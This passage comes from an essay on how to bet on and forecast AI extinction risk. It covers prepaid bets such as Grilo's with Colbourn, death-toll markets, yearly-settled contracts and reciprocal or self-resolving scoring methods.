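Prepaid bets let the pessimist collect up front, but the optimist has to trust a borrower who expects never to repay. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes an earlier bet with Colbourn. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt advanced AI, and Colbourn owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027.

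Grilo estimated the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. He compared the bet with shares returning 5% a year and calculated that it would be worthwhile if he could expect to receive at least 60% of the repayment. His main concern was therefore whether Colbourn would pay.

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay the money, which is the break-even point without discounting. But the bet costs him about 21% a year after inflation, and he could borrow against cryptocurrency at around 10%. In the comments on Grilo's post, he said his main motive was to show how seriously he took the risk. He also thought PauseAI could do more good with the money now, and expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

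Collateral would protect the lender but remove much of the benefit to the borrower. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the end of the world than if he had refused the bet. He had also heard that a contract using his house as security would probably be unenforceable.

An analyst can still check one borrower's answers against each other. Someone willing to repay $200 in 2028 for $100 today should also be willing to repay $200 in 2030, if money will be worth no more to her then, because she would have longer to use the money and a greater chance of never repaying it. The largest repayment she accepts should therefore never fall as the deadline moves later. The analyst doesn't need to estimate her discount rate for this check, but does need offers for several dates, and the bets with Caplan and Grilo each had only one date.

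### Earlier and less drastic events

People who win bets on smaller disasters would probably still be alive to spend the money. The Manifold user Scrooge McDuck created markets on different death tolls from AI, hoping to show how the probability falls as the toll rises. The price for a higher toll should not exceed the price for a lower one, since a disaster that kills at least ten million people cannot be more likely than one that kills at least a thousand.

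Extending the curve to extinction requires an assumption about its shape. Scrooge McDuck expects something like a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll reduces the probability by a similar factor, as with wars and plagues. People who fear a sudden AI takeover expect few deaths before an event that kills everyone, so they could accept every price on the curve and still reject the extrapolation.

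A contract on AI killing at least ten million people, with no upper limit on deaths, also leaves nobody to collect if everyone dies. A trader might assign a 1% probability to AI killing at least ten million people but not everyone, and a 10% probability to extinction, for a total of 11%. She would pay only about 1 cent for a contract that pays $1 in either case, because she can collect only in the first. The contract's price is therefore not an upper bound on the probability of extinction.

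Financial markets offer other indirect bets. *Betting on AI risk* suggests long-dated put options or bets on greater volatility, which would pay if other investors became alarmed while there was still time to spend the winnings. The essay concludes that no bet is available to someone who expects catastrophe without warning.

An economic measure such as unemployment can also serve as an earlier milestone. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD*, describes betting Manheim $2,000 to $1,000 that US unemployment in 2027 will be lower than 8%. At those stakes, Manheim breaks even if the chance of unemployment reaching 8% is one in three. He thought the odds were close to fair, but said the money would be worth more to him if he won. If it were worth twice as much, he would break even at a 20% chance.

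Either man can expect to collect if he wins, and an analyst can compare the odds with other unemployment forecasts. But one of Manheim's reasons for betting was that economic policy might cause a recession, so the bet is only partly about AI.

### Yearly settlement at the market price

A long contract could instead settle every year at the price of a new contract with the same final deadline. A trader who thinks AGI is underpriced would profit as soon as others agreed with her, perhaps years before the milestone.

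If others don't come to agree with her, she gains nothing. Suppose the true chance is 40% but everyone expects next year's contract to trade at 10 cents. She pays 10 cents today and receives 10 cents next year. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a market that settles on its own price a bubble without fundamental value. Its example is a market on whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The repeat studies took too long, so the organizers paid traders according to the final prices. The market was right about 75% of the time, but traders had expected to be paid based on the real results, so this accuracy is not evidence for the method.

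In a chain of contracts on an AGI announcement, the last contract still depends on the event. A trader can keep buying until then, though this puts her back in a long-term position. In a chain on extinction, the last Yes share is worthless to its holder. A buyer one year earlier who realizes this will pay nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

The movement test would still work on the yearly prices, since traders shouldn't be able to predict the next settlement. But a price that stays at 10 cents passes the test whatever the true probability is.

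### Questions settled by other forecasts

The most developed alternative scores forecasters against other people's forecasts instead of the outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into two groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. In a randomized experiment on questions with known outcomes, these forecasters were as accurate as people scored on the outcomes, and both were more accurate than a group with no accuracy incentive.

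The method can reward forecasters who do no research. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all research the question carefully and answer 500 million, or all answer zero without doing any research. No one would gain by changing her answer alone in either case. Karger and colleagues show that one forecaster whom the others know to be diligent is enough to rule out the lazy answer, as long as everyone expects careful research to lead to the same number.

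*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) turns the idea into a market. Forecasters report one after another, and after each report the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Each of the others earns more the closer her forecast is to the final one, relative to how close the previous forecast was. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier reports, so her forecast can substitute for the actual outcome.

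Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that forecasters share the same prior beliefs and that each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others' given the true answer.

People who forecast AI risk don't seem to share prior beliefs. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, had specialists and superforecasters discuss their forecasts for four months. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. A superforecaster paid to predict the specialists' median would therefore have to report a higher risk than she believes.

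An organizer could ask the same people to predict the median answer of each of the two reference groups and compare the predictions. If they are far apart, a forecast scored this way depends heavily on which reference group the organizer chose. The logical checks on deadlines and severity would still apply, but they would not catch a mistake that a whole group shares if the group's answers are consistent with each other.

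Short-term questions with real outcomes would help show which group deserves more trust. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such methods may bring only modest gains, and only for forecasts one to five years ahead. That range might cover a contract on an AGI announcement before 2030, but not a question about extinction by 2100.
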